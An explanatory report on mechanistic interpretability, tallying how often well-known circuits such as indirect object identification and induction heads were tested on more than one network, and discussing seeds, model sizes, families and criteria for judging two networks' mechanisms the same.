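# How often are interpretability mechanisms tested on more than one network?

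## What does it mean to test a mechanism beyond one network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) liken it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers worked out many of the field's best-known explanations in a single trained network. Testing whether the same explanation holds in a second network requires separate experiments.

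### What fixes a trained network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in those operations. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them on successive batches of text until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A trained network is the resulting set of weights.

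*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a "model instance" by its architecture (the layout of the operations), its starting weights and its training data. The order of the data also affects the final weights. In practice, a random number called the training seed sets the starting weights, the data order or both, so changing the seed produces a different network. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra copies of each of five models from Pythia, an open family of language models, changing only the seeds. Copies of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers on two sets of science questions agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled near 0.5.

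### The parts inside

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It represents each token of the input as a list of numbers and updates that list through 12 layers. Leaving out some details, the update in layer *l* is

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + f(*l*),

where h is the token's running representation, a is what the attention heads add and f is what the MLP layer adds (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network).

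Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mostly from the tokens with high weights; researchers say the head "attends to" those tokens. An MLP layer transforms the information already at each token position, one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, and a label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's representation into logits, one score for every possible next token, where a higher score means a higher probability.

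A circuit is a small set of these parts, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour.

### The running example: who got the drink?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To get this right, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

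The measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Researchers use activation patching to find out which heads matter for a task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method step by step. It needs a second, corrupted sentence that differs from the original in the fact of interest. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) keep the opening and end with "Mary gave a drink to", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The researcher runs the corrupted sentence and saves the internal signals, then runs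 the original sentence and replaces one head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference collapses, that head carried information about which name to choose. If the difference doesn't change, either the head is irrelevant or another head can do the same job. Patching from the original run into the corrupted one shows which parts are sufficient to restore the original answer.

The choice of corruption decides what the experiment can detect. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names in the sentence, which removes the repetition altogether, whereas the "Mary gave" version keeps a repetition and changes only whose name it is. They also restricted each patch to one route through the network, a method they called path patching, and worked backwards from the output. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

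| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the final token and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
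| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when researchers disable the name movers |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer |

Circuit explanations are usually judged by their faithfulness, meaning how much of the full network's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disrupted. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLP layers in place, so the 87% concerns only attention heads. The account is incomplete even in the network where it was found. When the team searched for the sets of heads whose removal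 from both the circuit and the full model would make the two differ most, the difference reached 3.09 logits.

### Three ways to check it

A reproduction runs the same analysis again on the same network. For the IOI circuit, this means downloading GPT-2 small, running the code that Wang and colleagues released, and looking for the same 26 heads and the same 87%. A match rules out bugs and misreported numbers but gives no information about other networks.

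A reanalysis keeps the same network but changes the prompts, the settings or the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reanalyzed the IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The published circuit specifies connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues had tested it by disrupting whole heads, so Miller and colleagues disrupted individual connections instead. They found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the circuit accounts for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Mistakes are rare (225 in a held-out set of 26,000 sentences), so they barely affect an average over all sentences. Reanalysis matters here because a finding that depends on the measuring method may not be true of even one network, and there is little point in looking for it in a second.

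A cross-network test looks for the finding in a network with different weights. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has roughly three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They wrote that the circuit "reproduces on a larger GPT2 model". "Reproduces" can also describe repeating a test on the same network, so anyone who wants to know how often findings have been tested on a second network has to check the list of models.

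### How far away is the second network?

Cross-network tests themselves vary a good deal, depending on what else changes along with the weights.

The smallest change is another training seed, with the architecture, data and settings held fixed. Nobody should expect head 9.6 to be a name mover again, because, as Trott points out, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes three training runs that began with the same random weights in the main body of the network but differed in their starting token embeddings, data order and tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens). They ended with no induction head in common. It makes more sense to look for heads that do the same jobs and connect in the same way, wherever they are in the network.

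If a circuit reappears when the model is retrained with new random seeds, it comes from the training setup rather than from chance. If it doesn't, that undermines the original finding, because only chance differed between the runs. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one 160-million-parameter Pythia model, all 91 to 99% accurate on indirect object identification (IOI). For each run, they looked for the smallest set of heads that could switch the model's answer in more than 90% of sentence pairs. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the last run, the smallest set the search found had five. These counts don't show what each head does, so the runs might still use the same method, spread over more or fewer heads. But a paper that studied only one run could have reported one, two, three or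 five heads, depending on the run.

A bigger step is to test the mechanism on another size of model from the same family. The number of layers and heads changes, but the training recipe stays roughly the same. The Pythia models suit this test well because *Pythia* (2023) trained every size with consistent data ordering, which removes one source of difference. A success suggests that work on small models can inform work on large ones, as most people in the field hope. A failure is harder to interpret. A larger network cannot start from the smaller one's weights, so the random start always changes along with the size, and either could be the cause.

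Merullo and colleagues found all the components of the original circuit in GPT-2 medium, but its one active negative mover head behaved differently. The negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, while this head attends only to the second mention of the subject (the second "John" in the example) and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model reach the right answer. The difference could be due to size or to the seed, and we can't tell which from one network of each size.

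Moving to another model family changes the developer, the training text, the tokenizer and often details of the architecture all at once. Tigges and colleagues studied IOI in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found a broadly similar algorithm. Here too, some heads had opposite effects in different models. Heads that suppress names already present in the text hurt performance in GPT-2 small and help it in Pythia. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compared six models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Schiffman looked for a small shared subspace of the models' internal signals, without requiring the heads to match, and found one at each of two places in the sentence.

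A finding that survives this step doesn't depend on anything specific to how OpenAI built its models. The explanation presumably lies in what the networks still share, which is the transformer design, the task and broadly similar training text. A failure to replicate across families limits how widely the finding applies, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the families differ in so many ways. The comparison stops making much sense when the architectures are too different. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that a 370-million-parameter Mamba model solves IOI differently, partly by using convolutions to shift the names one position forward. That result hardly counts against a circuit made of attention heads.

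So the more the second network differs from the original, the more informative a success is and the less informative a failure is. But a success on a very different network doesn't replace tests on similar ones. Finding the circuit in one Pythia model shows that it can arise under another training recipe. It doesn't show how often the circuit would arise if someone trained that same model ten more times.

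### The universality hypothesis

The underlying conjecture is the universality hypothesis, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on networks that classify images. It holds that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle. The researchers had seen curve detectors in several image networks with different architectures and suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, but they called their evidence anecdotal and said they had not yet put enough effort into comparing networks.

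How much a study of one network tells us about others depends on whether the universality hypothesis holds. If it does, Olah and colleagues imagined, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features from whichever network is easiest to study. If it is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Rai and colleagues likewise conclude that, without universality, every new language model and every new task needs its own investigation.

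Wang and colleagues defended their close study of GPT-2 small by comparing it to biologists' work on model organisms, which yields discoveries valuable beyond one species. Schiffman instead starts from the worry that such a study "risks describing accidents of one training run". The comparison with biology is fair, but it assumes that networks have much of their machinery in common, which biologists had to establish for species. Olah and colleagues made this point by asking whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had entirely different organelles.

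They also allowed for an intermediate case, in which some lessons carry over from one model to the next and others have to be learned from scratch. The IOI results so far look most like this case, because the broad method recurs but the number of heads varies, as does the direction of some heads' effects. If this case holds, no general principle can predict which parts of a particular finding will carry over, so researchers have to examine a second network to find out.

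## How many landmark findings were tested on another network when published?

Researchers checked at least four of eleven well-known mechanisms on a second network when they published them. They repeated their main causal tests on many networks only for induction heads. None of the eleven has a recorded test on a second training seed.

These numbers come from a tally made for this report. It includes the seven circuits in Rai and colleagues' table of known circuits, plus three findings that they discuss elsewhere in their review and link to particular networks or to several language models: the multiple-choice circuit, negative heads and successor heads. It also includes curve detectors, from the essay *Zoom In*, to represent work on image networks.

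A second network is any network whose weights differ from the first one's, regardless of other differences, so testing new prompts on the original network doesn't count. In a full repeat, the researchers reran the tests behind their main claim on the second network. Anything less is a spot check, such as a paragraph in the discussion or a look at one step of the mechanism.

The table's entries for induction heads, indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than come from the original papers, and the entry for curve detectors comes from *Zoom In*. For the other seven findings, the table lists the networks that Rai and colleagues name. Rai and colleagues credit induction heads to a 2021 paper, which reports them in two-layer models without MLPs but not in one-layer models. The tally uses the 2022 follow-up instead because the same group argued there that induction heads matter in models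 of any size.

| Finding | What the mechanism does | Main network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors (2020) | Respond to curves at a certain angle in an image | InceptionV1, an image classifier | Several other image networks (spot check) |
| Induction heads (2022) | Continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text | 34 transformers | Full repeat in small models, weaker evidence in large ones |
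| IOI (2022) | Names the person who received something | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium (spot check) |
| Greater-than (2023) | Predicts an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | None |
| Docstring (2023) | Predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function | A four-layer toy model | None listed |
| Gender bias (2023) | Chooses a stereotyped pronoun after a profession | GPT-2 small | None listed |
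| Negative heads (2023) | Lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared | GPT-2 small | None listed |
| Multiple choice (2023) | Answers multiple-choice questions | Chinchilla 70B | None listed |
| Successor heads (2023) | Promote the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" | Several language models | Yes, details not given |
| Subject-verb agreement (2024) | Chooses "are" after "The keys in the cabinet" | Pythia-70M | None listed |
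| Arithmetic (2024) | Solves short sums such as 1 + 4 | Llama 3 8B | None listed |

The counts by type of change are:

- **Another training seed:** 0 of 11.
- **Another size:** 2 of 11 (induction heads and IOI).
- **Another family:** 2 of 11 (curve detectors and induction heads).

Rai and colleagues don't say how the models with successor heads differ, so successor heads could raise the count of findings tested across model sizes, the count tested across model families, or both.

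Between four and ten of the eleven findings had some kind of test on a second network when published. Four is a minimum because a review usually names the main network and can easily miss a check in an appendix. For example, Rai and colleagues list only GPT-2 small for IOI, although the original team also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium. Reviews may have missed similar checks for the six findings marked "none listed". The maximum is ten because only the greater-than paper shows that the work was limited to one network.

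The choice of main network is less open to this kind of error. Four of the eleven mechanisms (IOI, greater-than, gender bias and negative heads) were studied mainly in GPT-2 small. If OpenAI's training run gave that network some peculiarity, all four explanations could reflect it. The other language findings come mainly from networks ranging from a four-layer toy model to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. But the task changes along with the network, so this range doesn't show whether any one mechanism holds in networks of other sizes.

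### Induction heads had the widest test

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers throughout training. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. They measured it as the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative number means the model gains more from the earlier text.

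"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. When token A appears again, the head attends to B, the token that followed A earlier, and raises B's logit. The definition doesn't specify how the head finds B, so researchers can apply it to any transformer without first working out the circuit.

The main comparison covered twelve small models, some with MLP layers and some without, and six full-scale models with up to 40 layers. In models of every size with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. The team then altered the architecture, which changed when induction heads could form, and the timing of the improvement in in-context learning changed to match. In the small models, they also removed attention heads one at a time,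 more than 50,000 times across different stages of training. In-context learning fell greatly when they removed induction heads.

They did not run the removal experiments on the six full-scale models, because these were the most expensive part of the work. Olsson and colleagues rated the resulting evidence themselves:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
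| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

So the evidence is weaker for some of the 34 models than for others. In a large model, anything else that forms in the same short period would show the same correlation with in-context learning, and the paper acknowledges that its correlational evidence could be confounded. It argues that many of its measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes much of what a causal test in a large model would have to establish.

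The position of the induction heads varied with model size and design. They formed in the last layer of the small models without MLPs. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they formed more often in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models, most formed before the halfway point.

All the core models came from Anthropic, and the comparison varied their size and architecture but not the training seed. Olsson and colleagues partly made up for this by inviting outside researchers to comment and publishing two replications with the paper. One outside researcher, Tom Lieberum, applied the behavioural definition of induction heads to public models and found likely examples in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. The tally counts this as the spot check on other model families.

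Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his colleagues had reliably found induction heads in their own two-layer models without MLPs. To test the mechanism, they replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. The idealised pattern avoided 99% of the increase for the head that looks at the previous token. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) avoided about 65%, and adding longer matches avoided another 10%. These were toy models like those in the 2021 paper, and the replication that covered other model families tested only behaviour.

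### Many prompts, one network

The research on IOI was much more thorough, but it covered only one network, GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with sentences from 15 templates and used it to predict where the model would fail. Since the circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should confuse the model. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the usual story, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the failure.

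Wang and colleagues described their analysis of GPT-2 medium as preliminary and gave it one short paragraph in the discussion. As in GPT-2 small, a small number of heads acted directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. The researchers took this as a sign of more complex behaviour than that of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Finding the heads that act on the output was only the first of several steps in their analysis of the smaller model, and they reported no full circuit or faithfulness score for GPT-2 medium.

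The paper on greater-than has no second network at all. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible model should continue with a number above 32. If YY is the two-digit start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit answer y, their main measure is

probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > YY − sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY.

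The first measure, the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones, runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. If the model gave probability only to two-digit years, that would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones. A model could also score well by always answering 99, so the team used a second measure, p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1), which measures the jump in probability at the start year. GPT-2 small averaged 0.06 on it.

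The circuit was found by path patching with corrupted sentences in which the start year ends in 01, so that almost any answer is valid. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head had the largest direct effects. Attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 raise the probability of later years. The MLP in layer 8 works mainly through the other MLPs. Cutting its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its indirect routes.

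The circuit passed a demanding test in this one network. When the team gave the real sentence only to the connections in the circuit and the corrupted sentence to everything else, the probability difference fell only from 0.817 to 0.727. When they did the opposite, it dropped to −0.366, so the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. They also found that none of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP computes greater-than alone, but the summed effect of the ten most important ones gives a rough version of it.

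Hanna and colleagues devoted a section to whether the circuit generalizes to other prompts, rather than to other networks. For sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", the circuit alone recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. For a range of prices it recovered 88.9%. For a bare list of rising numbers it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP and two heads raised that to 90.3%. The circuit also became active where it shouldn't. When a prompt gave an end year and called for the start year, GPT-2 small still predicted a later number.

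These experiments give a good idea of when GPT-2 small uses the circuit, but they provide no evidence about whether another network has one. Hanna and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They listed the model's small size among their limitations and wrote that "studying larger models would confirm that our results hold". The experiment would also need some redesign for another model family. It relies on GPT-2's tokenizer splitting a year like 1732 into "17" and "32", and the team had to leave out years that are a single token, such as 1700. A model whose tokenizer splits years differently would need other prompts and perhaps another measure.

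### Which findings had wide coverage

The findings tested on the most networks concern single components that do one recognisable job, such as induction heads, successor heads and curve detectors. Once researchers have a test for the job, they can run it on every head or neuron of a new network and look for high scores. Lieberum could search two public model families this way without repeating Anthropic's analysis.

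Studies of features can cover even more networks. Rai and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for 100 features, chosen in advance, in seven language models of different sizes. One of the features was whether a text is in French. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect each feature from a handful of neurons, then compared its accuracy across models. An accurate classifier shows that those neurons carry the information but not that the model uses it, so these studies support weaker claims than studies of circuits do.

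Most explanations that join several parts into a circuit were studied mainly in one network. The table has seven of these (IOI, greater-than, docstring, gender bias, multiple choice, subject-verb agreement and arithmetic), and the tally records a second network only for IOI. To repeat such a finding fully, researchers have to trace the circuit again, because each step depends on the parts found in the previous one, and they have to interpret the parts again. This difference between single parts and whole circuits is probably the most reliable pattern in the tally, but it could shrink if some of the papers behind the "none listed" entries contain checks on other networks.

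### How the selection could mislead

With only eleven findings, reclassifying one changes any share by about nine percentage points. Rai and colleagues also say their table doesn't include every circuit researchers have found. The tally therefore describes some prominent papers and can't support an estimate for the whole field.

Looking only at landmark findings probably overstates how often mechanisms are tested on more than one network, because a mechanism found in many models is more likely to become famous than one found in a single model. Induction heads are the clearest example. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses them as a case study in three chapters. A random sample of circuit papers would contain fewer mechanisms that appear in many models.

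Relying on a review for seven of the entries biases the count in the opposite direction, because the review omits spot checks and perhaps some full repeats. The rule also excludes some famous work. Rai and colleagues discuss how models recall facts and how small networks learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), but they don't name the original networks, so neither finding has a row. Barez and colleagues include arithmetic in toy models alongside induction heads and IOI in their short history of the field. Leaving out the toy-model work matters most for the count of seeds, because small networks are easy to retrain and other researchers have compared the circuits that form from different random starts. The result of 0 of 11 applies to the mechanisms in the table and shouldn't be generalized to toy networks.

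Finally, the tally leaves out studies whose main purpose was to compare networks, such as the work of Tigges and colleagues on the Pythia models, which examined mechanisms that others had already described. Including such studies would change the question to whether anyone has ever tested a finding on another network.

### A larger count from conference papers

*Modelpedia* (2026), a searchable catalogue of what researchers have reported about existing AI models, covers many more findings, though of a looser kind. It includes 1,026 findings from papers accepted at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Most of the findings from 2025 are based on one model and one dataset, but a few are based on many more, up to 19 models and 11 datasets.

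Software did nearly all the collecting. The developers first scored the accepted papers by the words in their abstracts and peer reviews. Terms such as "activation patching", "llama-3" and "shortcut" raised the score, while "we propose" lowered it, because the developers wanted studies of existing models rather than new methods. They kept 972 papers, roughly the top 15%. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then read each paper and recorded the model, dataset and method behind every finding, with supporting quotations. About 45% of these papers contained no suitable finding, and the rest supplied about two each.

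The developers then had a second language model, Claude Opus 5, check the records. It confirmed all the findings but partly disagreed about the main measurement in around 20% of them. This check gives some protection against invented entries but less against missed models, which would make a finding look narrower than it was. Qwen could have overlooked a second model reported in an appendix, as a human reviewer might.

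*Modelpedia* counts models per finding, whereas the tally of eleven mechanisms counts them across a whole paper. Suppose a paper covers three models and reports a different finding about each. *Modelpedia* could then list three findings with one model each. So the share of findings that rest on one model could be higher than the share of papers that do.

Its definition of a finding also excludes most tests of training seeds. A claim counts only if it concerns a model that existed before the study, and the developers told Qwen to leave out models that the authors had trained themselves. Researchers who want to compare seeds usually have to train the copies, so the catalogue can show how often people study several released models but gives almost no information about how often they retrain one.

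*Modelpedia* also includes findings that aren't about mechanisms. One sample entry reports that GPT-4, when judging other models' answers, shares human raters' preference for style over factual accuracy. Most of the findings are correlational, meaning that the researchers compared measurements without changing anything inside the model. Only a minority come from changing the inside of a model and recording the effect, which is how researchers find and test circuits. *Modelpedia* doesn't report separately how many models were used for that minority. Its overall result fits the tally, since claims usually rest on a single model, but we can't tell from it whether circuit researchers rely on a single model more or less often than others who study AI models.

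### Which types of network researchers choose

A count of networks also doesn't show how different they are. The great majority of mechanistic research up to early 2025 covered three broad types: convolutional image networks such as InceptionV1, text models like BERT, which read a whole passage at once, and text models like GPT-2, which predict the next token. Each type contains many families. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama all belong to the third type, so a mechanism found in all three families would still have been tested on only one type.

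All ten language findings in the tally concern transformers. Some researchers have studied other designs, such as Mamba, but most study only transformers, so they usually can't tell which of their observations are specific to that design.

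## When do two networks count as having the same mechanism?

Before looking for a known mechanism in a second network, researchers have to decide what would count as finding it. The labels in the original paper aren't enough to decide this. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", which link adjectives to their nouns, as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14M. Those head numbers wouldn't carry over to a retrained copy, because swapping two heads and their weights within a layer leaves the network's output unchanged. The layer number is somewhat informative, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

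A researcher who wants the claim to apply to other networks has to restate it without the head numbers. There are several ways to restate it, and a replication can succeed under one version and fail under another.

### Five ways to match

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are identical. They compare cells by their gene expression, their connections or the timing of their activity. Trott proposes five comparable "axes of correspondence" for language models. The claims in this table are illustrations, not findings:

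| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim about a head |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the head does | Every network has a head that copies information from the previous token, and removing it damages the same behaviour |
| Developmental | When the head appears during training | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where the head is | The head is about halfway through the layers |
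| Relational | How the head interacts with other parts | An induction head in the next layer uses the head's output |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or signals | The head's weights always lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats a functional match as the minimum requirement, and probably the only strictly necessary one, because different systems can do the same computation in different ways. Matches on the other axes add confidence that two circuits are alike. Trott says induction heads match across models on the first four axes, although their depth varied with model size in the networks that Olsson and colleagues studied. As far as Trott knows, nobody has tested whether they match on the configurational axis.

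Trott argues that even if a program could map the circuits of every new model, researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits resemble each other and how they differ.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tried out two of the axes, developmental and positional, on one of the simplest kinds of head, which attends to the token just before the current one ("1-back attention"). The sample was nine training seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), or 36 networks, with 16 checkpoints for each. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Every network read sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the average 1-back attention is

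R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. Trott then tracked the highest score of any head in each network.

The timing was very similar across networks. The highest score began to climb at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. A single smooth curve fitted to all the networks, with training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Any curves that start low, rise at the same stage and then level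 off will correlate strongly, so these figures can hide smaller differences. In larger models, for example, 1-back attention appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

Agreement on position was weaker. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Position was mostly inconsistent across model sizes, though there was some sign that 1-back attention peaked in the middle layers and was lower in later ones. The positional results, unlike the developmental ones, did not hold up when Trott divided each head's 1-back attention by its attention to the current token. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads across retrained GPT-style models by their whole attention patterns and found better agreement on depth. Most heads had their closest match in a similar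 layer, although matches for middle-layer heads were more scattered.

These results don't establish what the heads do, because a head can attend to the previous token while the rest of the network does not use what it copies. Trott acknowledges that the study measured only attention and that a functional test would require intervening on the heads, for instance by removing them and checking what changes. The study therefore supports a claim about when a pattern of attention appears in Pythia models, and a weaker claim about where it appears.

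### Comparing methods without describing them

Researchers can use the functional or relational axis only after they have worked out what the parts do in both networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wanted a criterion that doesn't require this. They define an interpretation as a human-readable algorithm that describes how a network does a task, and an implementation as any network that the algorithm correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

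Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva approximate the definition with a test called Congruity. They make variants of networks 1 and 2 by disrupting parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave each network's method intact. They then compare the variants' internal signals by measuring how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other. Let p1 be the probability that two variants of network 1 are more similar to each other than to a variant of network 2, and p2 the same probability with the networks swapped. Then

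congruity = 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, both probabilities are 0.5 and congruity is 1. If each network's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble the other network's, both probabilities are 1 and congruity is 0. Congruity is also 1 if one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so a high score is convincing only when both are near 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on a case where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that rely on counting or finding duplicates, and produced 100 transformers of varying sizes for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, while comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms averaged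 0.01. The score therefore also reflects broad similarities between methods.

Sun and Toneva then measured congruity for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand Pythia-2.8B.

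The low score between families is harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training text and tokenizer, which could make their internal signals different even if they used the same method. Two Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva offer only a possible reason. They treat the Pythia circuit as different from GPT-2's, but the comparison by Tigges and colleagues can also support the looser claim that the algorithm is broadly similar. The IOI test compared sizes and families but not training seeds, so we don't know how two models that differ only in seed would score.

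Any criterion for whether two networks have the same mechanism depends on how detailed the interpretation is. The coarsest interpretation describes only inputs and outputs, such as taking in a sentence and outputting a name, so all networks that give the same answers count as having the same mechanism. If the description covers every neuron, hardly any two networks match. Sun and Toneva prove that equivalence reduces to giving the same answers unless researchers fix a level of detail. In Congruity, the choice of which parts to disrupt sets that level, so two teams that choose different parts could reach different verdicts on the same pair of networks.

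A comparison based on a sample of inputs can also miss a mechanism that the sample never triggers. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, showed this by training an image classifier to classify any digit stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. They compared checkpoints from before and after this training. On ordinary images, the outputs of checkpoints from the same period were only 0.09 more similar than those from different periods. A score computed from the weights gave a clearer gap of 0.24 without using any stamped images. But this score works only for networks built entirely from additions and multiplications, which excludes standard transformers.

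### The same features, rotated

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes a different reason why two networks can look unalike inside. Researchers usually treat features as directions in the space of a token's running representation, which has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M. McCann hypothesizes that transformers with the same architecture compute the same function, but with this space rotated. They would be like two maps of the same city, one with north at the top and the other with east. Both maps show the same streets, but the coordinates differ until someone turns one of the maps.

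The test uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a small number of active features and then rebuilds the signals from them. The measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed of Pythia-70M and applied it to eight others. In most layers the average score was negative. McCann then ran the same text through both networks and found the rotation R that brings their signals closest together:

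R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖,

where A₁ and A₂ are tables of the two networks' signals, one row per token. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. A model with about 104,000 parameters, trained on sequences of brackets, showed the same pattern. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so a feature's direction in one network would give no clue to its direction in another until someone had measured the rotation between them.

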